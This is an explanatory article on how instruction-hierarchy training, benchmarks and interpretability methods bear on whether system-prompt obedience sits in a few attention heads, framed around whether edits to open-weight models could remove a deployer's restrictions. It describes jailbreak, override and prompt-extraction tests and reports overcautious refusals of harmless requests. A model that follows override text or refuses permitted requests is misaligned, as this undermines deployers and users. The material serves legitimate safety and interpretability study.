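# How localized is system prompt control in language models, and what does that mean for tampering with open-weight models?

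## What is a system prompt, and how firmly does it control a model?

A system prompt is text that comes before a conversation with a language model and sets the model's role, rules and limits. Normally the deployer (the company that runs the model for its users) writes it and users never see it. Many commercial chatbots, from homework tutors to bank help desks, are general-purpose models given a system prompt.

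Suppose a garden-tool retailer downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The retailer's system prompt restricts the model to discussing the retailer's products, and a customer asks for help with a tax return. If the model declines, and no separate filter sits between it and the customer, then something in the model's parameters gave the retailer's instruction priority over the customer's request. The retailer would like to know whether that priority comes from a few identifiable parts of the network or from a tendency spread through all of it, and whether the restriction would survive if someone retrained the model or edited its parameters.

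### One stream of tokens

A model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chat application keeps its messages apart and gives each one a role, typically "system" for the deployer's text, "user" for the customer's, "assistant" for the model's own replies and "tool" for whatever a search engine, file or other program returns. The model never receives these separate messages. A piece of software, the chat template, first joins them into one long sequence and marks the joins with special tokens, the role tags. Chat models, according to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, "operate on linear sequences of tokens" and have no built-in handling of roles. (Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and maintains a widely used library for running them.)

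The organisations that train models each choose their own tags. Mistral-7B-Instruct has a pair of tags that open and close the user's turn, while Zephyr-7B has one tag per speaker. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that a model performs far worse with the wrong tags. Role names also vary. OpenAI's format for its open-weight gpt-oss models reserves the "system" message for settings such as reasoning effort and puts what most people call the system prompt in a "developer" message.

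A role tag is therefore just another token in the input, and it has no effect unless the model has been trained to respond to it. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that a language model runs every instruction as if it had full privileges, whereas an operating system separates privileged code from ordinary programs and denies those programs access to protected data. No access control enforces the retailer's rule, so the model gives it priority only because of training. The model does this only some of the time, and how often depends on the wording and can change with further training.

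### The parts of the network

Chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and sends it up through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At every token position the vector is a running total: each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. This running total is the residual stream. A layer makes two additions to it, one from its attention heads and one from a feed-forward block that works on each position in isolation. In a simplified form of the notation of Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, the residual stream at the last position $T$, after all $L$ layers, is

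$$h_T^{(L)} = h_T^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_T^{(\ell)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_T^{(\ell)}$$

where $h_T^{(0)}$ is the vector of the token itself, $a_T^{(\ell)}$ is what the attention heads of layer $\ell$ add, and $m_T^{(\ell)}$ is what its feed-forward block adds. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) From the final total the model computes a score for every possible next token. Because the total is a plain sum, researchers can ask how much each term contributed to a given word.

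An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for each position $t$ up to and including the current one, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $v_t$ is a vector that the head derives from the residual stream at position $t$. No other part of the network moves information between positions. The retailer's instruction to "discuss only our products" is at the start of the sequence and the reply is at the end, so any influence it has on the reply must at some point pass through attention heads. Zeng and colleagues count up to 1,024 heads in a smaller Llama model. The architecture does not determine whether the influence passes through a few of them or most of them.

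The weights are the entries of the matrices that produce these sums. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every conversation. Activations are the vectors that the network computes again for each input. Someone who has a copy of the model can change either the weights or the activations.

Fine-tuning a trained model means training it further on new data, which changes its weights. A model that has only been pre-trained just continues text, and the ability to answer questions and follow instructions comes largely from fine-tuning. Developers may train the model to imitate good example responses (supervised fine-tuning), reward the better of its own responses (reinforcement learning), or show it pairs of responses and make the preferred one more likely (preference optimisation).

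LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to chosen matrices, so that a matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, together they hold about 65,000. Whoever does the training can also confine the change to particular layers.

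### Teaching a model whose instruction wins

Training models to give some instructions priority over others began with Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI in 2024. They argued that models gave a deployer's system prompt and a stranger's text the same priority. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank user instructions, and user instructions outrank text from tools and documents. In one early example, which resembles the retailer's case, a system prompt sets up a car salesman bot. The bot should comply if a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not if a user tells it that it is now a gardening helper. They also counted requests that merely stray from the subject, such as a question about fluid dynamics, as instructions the model should ignore.

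To teach GPT-3.5 Turbo this, they built two kinds of training data. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the system and user messages and trained the model to respond as though it had received the request whole. For incompatible instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, improved by over 30%. Because the training data contained no jailbreaks, the second gain shows that the model had learned something more general than a list of known tricks. The model also became somewhat overcautious and sometimes refused harmless requests.

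By 2026 OpenAI had added a level. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) ranks system above developer above user above tool, where "developer" again means the deployer's message, and gives an exact rule for applying the ranking. Let $R_0$ be the set of all responses the model could give, and let $S_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting from the top. The model goes down the ranking and at each role narrows the set to $R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i$, unless that would leave no responses. In that case it ignores the role's instructions and keeps $R_i = R_{i-1}$.

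The retailer's rule limits the model to discussing the retailer's products. If a customer asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should reply in French. If the customer asks for tax advice, the model cannot follow both, so it should respond as if the customer had not asked.

It is hard to get a model to learn this rule rather than something that resembles it. Guo and colleagues worried about shortcuts. For example, a model that refuses whenever a password appears will look obedient in any test about guarding passwords. They therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures. They also kept the tasks easy enough for a small program to grade. During training, a second model wrote the conflicting messages and adapted them to the weaknesses of the model being trained. After reinforcement learning on this material,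 GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human attackers who adapted their attempts rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. But in comparisons with an older OpenAI model, its share of preferred answers fell from 71% to 66%.

Other successors change the training data or the objective. For their training set *Hiera-Suite*, Jiang and colleagues score and improve responses with rubrics that reflect the ranking. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes how to produce preferred and dispreferred responses by running two small text-processing programs, one for each competing instruction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily. A few researchers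 have also changed the network's input. One design, cited by Zeng and colleagues, adds a learned marker of its source to every token, so the model doesn't have to identify the source from boundary tags alone. Most developers of open-weight models disclose little about how they train on system prompts, so the evidence has to come from their models' behaviour.

### Older open models under conflict

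Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, put contradictory formatting rules into the system and user messages. For example, one rule required English and the other French, or one required at least ten sentences and the other fewer than five. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six such contradictions, then swapped the rules between the two messages, which gave 1,200 cases that a program could score. Three of their six models had open weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. These three followed a single rule in 75% to 90% of cases, but when the rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule and not the user's in 4.3% to 17.8%. Stating in the system prompt that the model must always follow the constraint helped Llama-3.1-70B, which reached 31.7% in its best condition, but did little for Qwen. GPT-4o, a closed model, averaged 40.8%.

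The open models followed the system prompt less often than a model with no preference between the two messages would. Each of the two conflicting rules was placed in the system prompt in turn, so a model that ignored the role tags and always chose its favourite rule would side with the system prompt half the time. (Geng and colleagues did find strong preferences for particular rules that had nothing to do with rank.) A score of 7% means that the model usually followed the user's message, which came later and contained the task, or that many of its replies satisfied neither rule. Llama-3.1-70B remarked on the contradiction in a fifth of its replies, and even in those it followed the system prompt only 31% of the time.

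*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of tasks. Its 3,538 examples include password guarding, tool use and ordinary language tasks such as extracting verbs. It also measures how well each model does the same tasks when everything arrives in one user message, to distinguish disobedience from inability to do the task.

| Model | Same tasks, single message | With conflicting instructions |
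|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (open) | 92.3% | 14.0% |
| Mistral-Large (open) | 87.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen-2-72B (open) | 87.6% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 91.9% | 70.0% |

The averages combine system-user conflicts with conflicts from earlier turns and tool outputs, and the results within them vary widely. Qwen-2-72B followed its system prompt in 99.5% of the classification cases but in 36% of the single-turn formatting cases. An earlier benchmark, *SysBench* (Qin et al., 2024), tested system prompts over several turns of realistic conversation and found that even basic control was brittle.

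### Open-weight models in 2026

Newer models follow system prompts much more often. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, five times each. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases, with each type of rule weighted equally. Closed models averaged 88.7% and open-weight models 78.6%. The benchmark also includes 1,824 conflicts between a user's task and instructions hidden in tool outputs, where the open-weight average drops to 55.5%.

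| Model | System over user, all rules | Topic and stance limits | Limits on which tools to call | User over tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium effort (closed) | 98.3% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 95.6% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 92.3% | 97.3% | 81.5% | 77.7% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 98.6% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 89.0% | 66.7% | 65.9% |
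| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 95.4% | 41.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 72.6% | 41.3% | 5.4% |

Limits on topic and stance, like the garden-tool retailer's, are the rules that models follow best, with 93.8% compliance across all 32 configurations. Rules that permit only a certain topic reach 97.1%, while a blanket ban on calling any tool holds in just 53.2% of cases. Wording also matters a good deal. On a matched set of 99 cases, adding an instruction to ignore attempts to override a plainly stated rule raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. For Qwen 3 235B-A22B, the added text raised it from 33.1% to 70.6%.

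The rise in scores since 2025 reflects less progress than the headline numbers suggest. GPT-4o, possibly in slightly different versions, scored 41% in *Control Illusion*, 70% in *IHEval* and 86% in the system-over-user part of *IH-BENCHMARK*. That is a difference of about 45 points for nearly the same model, so a percentage for "system prompt obedience" means little unless the reader knows which test was used. Part of the difference comes from scoring. McCauley and colleagues count a refusal as a pass when the rule is a prohibition, whereas in *Control Illusion* a refusal satisfies neither rule. Blanket refusal cannot explain the high scores, however, because the same models passed 96.6% of control cases in which the system prompt and user agreed.

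The two Gemma rows come from identical weights, but the model writes out its reasoning before answering in only one of them. Reasoning added 3 points in tests with conflicting users and 15 points in tests with conflicting tool outputs. For the smaller Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the gains were 7 and 26 points. Some of a modern model's obedience therefore depends on the text it writes before its answer. Researchers who examine only the internal state just before the first word of a reply could miss that part.

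Another benchmark suggests how narrow the trained habit is. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions numbered priorities, with up to 12 levels, and puts all the conflicting ones in a single message. Role tags don't help there, so the model has to work out from the numbers which instruction takes priority. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks. GPT-5.4, which was nearly flawless in the HiddenLayer test, passed 39.4%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, passed 34.1%.

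These scores are not obedience rates, since breaking any one of the half-dozen or more applicable rules fails the whole task. But when the researchers varied the coding tasks by adding levels and conflicts while holding the number of applicable rules constant, scores still fell by 7 to 24 points between the easiest and hardest versions. Changing the notation for the priorities lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on those coding tasks by another 8 points each. Most likely, training on role tags teaches models to handle role tags, while ranking instructions in general is a separate skill that relies heavily on written reasoning. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks without written reasoning and 60.9% with a great deal of it.

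### Readier to refuse, little better at judging

Many system prompts contain safety rules, and for these it is easy to mistake one effect for another. Suppose a model refuses more harmful requests after the deployer adds such a rule. It may have become better at recognising harm, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It needs two rates: $H$, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $FA$ (for "false alarms"), the share of harmless ones that it refuses. With $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

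$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and $c$ measures the model's overall reluctance to refuse. A model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests has a $d'$ of about 2.56 and a $c$ of 0. If a new system prompt raises those rates to 95% and 18%, $d'$ stays about the same and $c$ falls to about −0.36. The deployer sees the model refuse more harmful requests, but the model is no better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

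The study tested 72 system prompts on 13 models, using the same requests throughout. The prompts fell into eight families, such as "refuse", "clarify" and "answer", and had three levels of explicitness. The prompt's family had a large effect on $c$ (partial eta squared 0.286, a measure of how much variation a factor explains after accounting for the other factors) and a small one on $d'$ (0.080). All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts. More explicit prompts also raised the readiness to refuse, but left $d'$ almost unchanged, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 for the three levels. The choice of model did predict $d'$.

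Each of the three newest closed models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests, too few to tell us much about any one of them. The evidence is stronger for the other ten models, which answered 850 requests per prompt and showed an even wider gap, 0.360 against 0.063. A small language model labeled most of the replies. In a human check of 105 replies, the human labels matched the original ones 69% of the time, though most disagreements were over replies that offered a safe alternative.

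A safety prompt seems to work largely by increasing the model's existing readiness to refuse. So a researcher who compares a model's activations with and without such a prompt may well find the part that governs refusal and mistake it for the part that reads and ranks instructions. The retailer's topic rule could work quite differently.

### Why weak obedience is hard to locate, and hard to miss

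Researchers still study the older open models because they are small, familiar and easy to take apart. Zeng and colleagues used the same three that did so badly in *Control Illusion*. To locate a behaviour, a researcher typically disables part of the network and checks whether the behaviour becomes less frequent, but a drop is hard to detect in a model that obeys its system prompt in only 7% of conflicts. If disabling a part halves that rate, the researcher needs roughly 640 test prompts with the part intact and a separate 640 with it disabled to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. For a model that starts at 90%, about 16 of each are enough. Even the 7% may not reflect any obedience, since some replies are in English, as the system prompt required, because the model defaults to English.

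The retailer has the same problem when it checks whether a modified copy of its model still follows the system prompt. Everyday use reveals little, because most customers ask about garden tools, and those requests don't conflict with the system prompt. A copy that no longer followed the system prompt at all could seem normal until a customer asked about a tax return. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, Qwen 3 235B-A22B passed 95% of the control cases, which contain no conflict, but failed two in five of the cases with a conflict.

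## What would show that system prompt control is localized?

A behaviour is localized if it depends on a small, identifiable set of components, so that changing them alters the behaviour and little else. A component is any separable part of the network, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a direction in the space of activations. Reports of localization often conflate four claims. The first is that information about the system prompt can be read from some place in the network. The second is that changing the activations there changes whether the model obeys the prompt, which gives the place causal leverage. The third is that removing the place's contribution destroys obedience, which makes the place necessary. The fourth is that this removal leaves the model's other abilities intact, which makes the place specific to obedience.

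The retailer should worry most if a handful of attention heads are both necessary for system prompt control and specific to it. A small edit to those heads could then stop the model from following the rule about garden tools without making it worse at answering ordinary customers.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations at one place to predict a fact about the input, such as whether the system prompt restricts the topic.

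Probes can easily detect a system prompt's content, because the text is in the input and every attention head can attend to it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B-it four personas in its system prompt. One was neutral, and the other three were sycophants who agreed with people out of warmth, to win favour or to avoid conflict. From layer 14, the earliest layer examined, onward, probes identified the persona with 100% accuracy. A language model that judged only the replies was about 58% accurate.

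High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, explains that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property, that later layers may not use the information, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise. A probe for the retailer's rule might just detect the word "only". The researcher therefore needs test prompts that hold such surface features constant, and a comparison probe trained on shuffled labels.

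Experiments confirm that a direction can reveal information in a model without strongly affecting the model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the broader category that a concept belongs to was readable in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that revealed the category had only weak control over the model's word predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe that separates true statements from false ones into the features it relies on, then disabled some of them. Disabling the features closest to the probe's direction had relatively little effect. Disabling features chosen also for how they activate changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often.

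### Changing the activations

To test for causal leverage, a researcher has to intervene while the model runs. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. The retailer's researcher could run the model on the tax question with and without the topic rule, then copy one head's output from the run with the rule into the run without it. If the model now declines to discuss tax, that head's output has leverage. Steering is a coarser way to change activations, for instance by adding a vector to the residual stream. The vector is often the average difference between activations under two contrasting sets of prompts.

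Any large enough steering vector will change what a model writes, so experiments need to control for the vector's size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared learned steering vectors with three controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that affected unrelated prompts as strongly as the learned ones did. The learned vectors shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the controls shifted it by close to zero. The paper does not claim that the learned direction is the model's unique representation of the behaviour, since other directions might work as well.

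*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models toward a task with vectors of equal length. In Llama, the task vector had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the task vector had an effect of 0.544, but three structured vectors not designed for the task had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector had an effect of only 0.175, so with random vectors as the only control, the Qwen result would have looked specific to the task.

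A direction can also switch a behaviour on without being the only thing that keeps it on. When Jain and colleagues added eight directions associated with the favour-seeking persona to a neutral run, they recovered 98% of the shift in behaviour. When they removed such directions from runs with a sycophantic system prompt, the model's next-word predictions changed little. For all three personas, the effect was under 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. Zeroing a whole layer does enormous damage, so other effects look small by comparison, and a change in the next word is only a proxy for a change in behaviour. Even with these caveats, the contrast between adding and removing directions is large enough to show the difference.

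### Removing a component

Ablation, the standard test of whether a component is necessary, removes the component's contribution to see what breaks. One method sets a head's output to zero, but this also removes the head's average output, which later layers rely on. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, argues that this damage makes the head look more important than it is, and instead freezes each head at its average, which removes only what varies with the input. A third method, resampling, replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these methods remove different amounts of the relevant signal, and that with zeroing or averaging the amount varies from prompt to prompt. Two researchers who ablate the same head may therefore be running different experiments.

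The basic control for necessity is to ablate the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers. To test specificity, the researcher measures performance on unrelated tasks before and after ablation, because a model reduced to gibberish also stops obeying its system prompt. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found heads in the first two layers of several models whose removal causes this kind of general damage. Zeroing one of them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on general tests. On programming tasks, the model then returned the same function for checking prime numbers, whatever the question. That head would pass any test of necessity for system prompt obedience, but the retailer would learn nothing about system prompt control from the result.

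One good unrelated task for testing obedience would be to give the model the same instructions in a single message with nothing to contradict them, as *IHEval* does. If scores on that task also fall sharply, the researcher has found a part that is necessary for following instructions in general.

### An invented example with a backup head

Suppose a system prompt requires a reply in English and the user asks for French. The model's choice depends on a margin, which is the score for beginning in English minus the score for beginning in French. Researchers can estimate how much each attention head adds to this margin by direct logit attribution. In this example, with invented numbers, three heads that favour the system instruction add 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the margin, and the heads that favour the user subtract 1.2 in total.

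| Invented case | For the system prompt | For the user | Margin | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.8 | English |
| Largest head removed | 0.3 + 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.7 | French |
| Largest head removed, backup adds 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.2 | English |

In the last row, the model still obeys the system prompt, although it has lost the head that supplied three quarters of the prompt's support. A researcher who only counts English replies would conclude that the head doesn't matter, even though the margin fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The backup head is harder to find because it contributes nothing in the intact model, so removing it alone has no more effect than removing an irrelevant head.

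### Backups in real models

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers have studied in detail. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. Three heads contribute much of the signal for that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added up.

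Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head for any score that measures heads one at a time in the intact model. Their remedy is to ablate each candidate head $u$ twice, once with the main set of heads $S$ in place and once without it, and to rank candidates by the growth in effect:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ absent}) - \text{effect}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ present})$$

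The growth is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for the invented backup and 0 for an irrelevant head. On GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that most closely matched the real set in depth and in the damage their removal did. Removing those sets exposed the backups no better than guessing (40%), so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

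Ahmad and colleagues dispute the picture of a spare part that switches on. They suggest that the apparent backup works against the main component all along, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. To tell the two apart, they weakened the main component by degrees. If $\lambda$ is the strength of its signal, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for no signal, they predict that another component's contribution follows a straight line,

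$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

with a negative $\gamma$ for a component that opposes the main one. The invented backup fits with $a = 0.9$ and $\gamma = -0.9$: it contributes 0 at full strength and 0.9 once the signal is gone. At half strength the line predicts 0.45 from the backup, for a margin of +0.50. A spare part that stays off until the main head has failed completely would leave the margin at +0.05.

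Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components on a true-or-false task in four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of these, 68 responded to the main component's strength, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the components' contributions at half strength with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed this straight-line rule. Ahmad and colleagues concede that other smooth curves might fit about as well, but a sudden switch would not. Whether compensation is gradual or sudden, the effect of ablating the main component understates its contribution. If the response is linear, even partial weakening triggers some compensation, so a slightly damaged model may look less damaged than it is.

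The same task also provides evidence for localization. In each of the four models, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the true-or-false answer, even though the networks have hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Five heads or a community

Wang's study shows that a short list of heads can be badly misleading. Wang examined induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The test input is a string of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model that can copy predicts the second half much better than the first, and the size of the improvement measures its copying ability. Wang removed the five heads in each model whose attention looked most like induction. Separately, Wang used the weights alone to group heads into communities that are well placed to pass information to each other, then removed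 the whole community that contained most of the five.

| Model | Heads in the community | Ability lost without the five heads | Ability lost without the community | Ability lost without equally many outside heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
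| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means that the repeat became harder to predict than the original. The five heads that most looked like the mechanism never accounted for the whole ability, and in two models they hardly mattered. In GPT-2 medium, removing the rest of the community but keeping these five heads destroyed 75% of the ability, so they were not enough on their own.

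Some rows are more reliable evidence than others. GPT-Neo is so fragile that removing random heads does as much harm as removing the induction heads, and Wang treats this result as a caveat. The communities in the larger models are also too big to call "few" heads, since 443 heads is 43% of Pythia-2.8B. The clearest cases are GPT-2 small and medium, where an eighth to a fifth of the heads carry nearly all of the ability and random sets of the same size carry almost none.

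Jain and colleagues looked for heads that stand in for one another in their sycophantic Gemma model. Removing their six top-priority heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed effect of removing each one separately, and they conclude that the heads compensate for each other. But the result would be the same if the heads acted in sequence, because removing a second head adds little once the first is gone, or if they had opposing effects. In GPT-2 small, where the backup heads are well understood, joint removal did more damage than the sum of the separate removals, as one would expect when each head covers for the loss of another. The sycophancy result therefore shows that the heads interact strongly, and substitution is one possible explanation.

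They also found that removing the head whose attention shifted most under the sycophantic system prompts, in layer 26, had almost no effect on the output. The head most specific to sycophancy, in layer 30, showed nothing unusual in its attention. A researcher who looked for "system prompt heads" by checking which heads attend to the system prompt could pick the wrong ones.

### Few of what?

"A few parts of the network" can mean few layers, attention heads, dimensions or changed parameters, and a behaviour can be concentrated in one of these senses but spread out in another. A single layer of a typical 8-billion-parameter model contains 32 attention heads and over 200 million parameters, so finding that one layer matters may still leave much to search.

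A behaviour can depend on few dimensions of the residual stream without depending on few heads. The favour-seeking persona in Gemma is the most compact of the three in the residual stream, where eight directions nearly reproduce it, yet Jain and colleagues found no head devoted to it. The warm persona did have dedicated heads, 26 of the 96 tested. In an even more compact case, Wang found that deleting two dimensions of the residual stream destroyed 82% to 96% of the copying ability in six models, including Pythia-6.9B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions. But Wang deleted them at every layer, so the intervention affected the whole depth of the network. The two dimensions are necessary for copying in these models but far from specific to it, because deleting them also seriously harmed ordinary text prediction. The probability of the correct next token fell to about a quarter of its former value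 in GPT-2 large, the mildest case, and to less than a ten-thousandth in Pythia-2.8B.

Counting changed parameters is also ambiguous, because a LoRA add-on has few trained parameters but can alter every entry of the matrix it modifies. If a small add-on changes the behaviour, that shows that training a few parameters was enough to change it, but it is little evidence of where the behaviour was located before. The easiest place to edit a behaviour is also not always where it is located.

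### The case for small sets of heads

Bair and colleagues make the strongest case that many abilities do sit in few heads. They tested mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Removing heads one at a time takes over a thousand evaluations for an 8-billion-parameter model, so they borrowed a method from signal processing called compressed sensing. They switched off many random groups of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and solved

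$$y = \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ lists the accuracies, each row of $\Phi$ records which heads were turned off, $x$ is the unknown effect of each head, and $\varepsilon$ is everything the model of the data leaves out. A penalty pushes most entries of $x$ to zero, on the assumption that few heads matter. One or two hundred evaluations were usually enough.

Zeroing the top five heads lowered scores by 7 to 80 points on the target task and by 0.1 to 3.7 points on general tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing five heads chosen with one set of mathematics problems lowered scores by 41 points on those problems and by 60 on a different set of arithmetic questions. Two of these heads accounted for most of the 41-point drop, and earlier research had found that they attend to the first and second number in a sum. This is good evidence that the heads are both necessary for the task and specific to it,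 and the agreement with independent work makes a chance result unlikely.

The finding by Bair and colleagues is compatible with Wang's results because the two studies chose heads differently. Wang chose heads by how they looked and then tested whether they mattered, whereas Bair and colleagues chose heads because removing them hurt performance. Bair and colleagues also zeroed heads, which by Wang's argument exaggerates the harm. The models did poorly when most heads other than their five were switched off, so those five are not enough on their own.

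The equation also assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, but backups violate this assumption. In the invented example, removing the largest head causes a drop of 0.6 if the backup is present and 1.5 if it is not. A single entry of $x$ cannot equal both, so the difference goes into $\varepsilon$. The method finds abilities that lack good backups but may understate those that have them.

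Bair and colleagues write that larger models localize their abilities more strongly, but removing five heads lowered the mathematics score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 23 points and that of the 7-billion-parameter model by 61. Hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security was only weakly localized in Llama-3.1-8B. In two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced scores on this knowledge to chance, but it also lowered scores on a general multiple-choice exam, so the head seems to handle a question format. A search for system prompt heads could make the same mistake if all its test cases share a format, such as a conflict between two languages.

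### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Researchers often say that a head has a role, such as "selects addition", when removing it damages the behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its original activation repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a fourth test, which is to copy the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carries a request to add, the model should then add.

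Quirke first ran the same kind of ablation as Bair and colleagues on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, so necessity and specificity held up in most cases. The transfer test then compared each copied activation with several controls: an activation from a prompt that asks for the same computation as the target, an activation from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation, and random changes of the same size. Quirke also copied a prompt's own activation back into it to check that the procedure itself did no harm. To pass, the copied activation had to beat the controls and change which answer the model preferred, not just slightly raise one answer's score.

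Five heads that Qwen uses for clock arithmetic show why the controls matter. Removing them cut the probability of the correct answer to about 15% of its former value, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke copied that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the answer that addition would give became more than three times as likely. But copying it from another subtraction prompt raised the probability of the same answer even more, so the head was carrying something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. Quirke's paper lists eight such cases, each a single head or a set of heads that passed the tests of necessity, readability and repair but failed to transfer.

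A version of this test for system prompts could use two conversations. In the first, the system prompt requires English, the user asks for French, and the model obeys the system prompt. In the second, the system prompt requires French, the user asks for English, and the model follows the user. The researcher copies the suspect head's activation from the first conversation into the second. The reply should change from English to French if the head carries the priority of system over user, and stay in English if it carries only "answer in English". Ablation alone could not distinguish these cases, because removing either kind of head would make the model disobey the system prompt in the first conversation.

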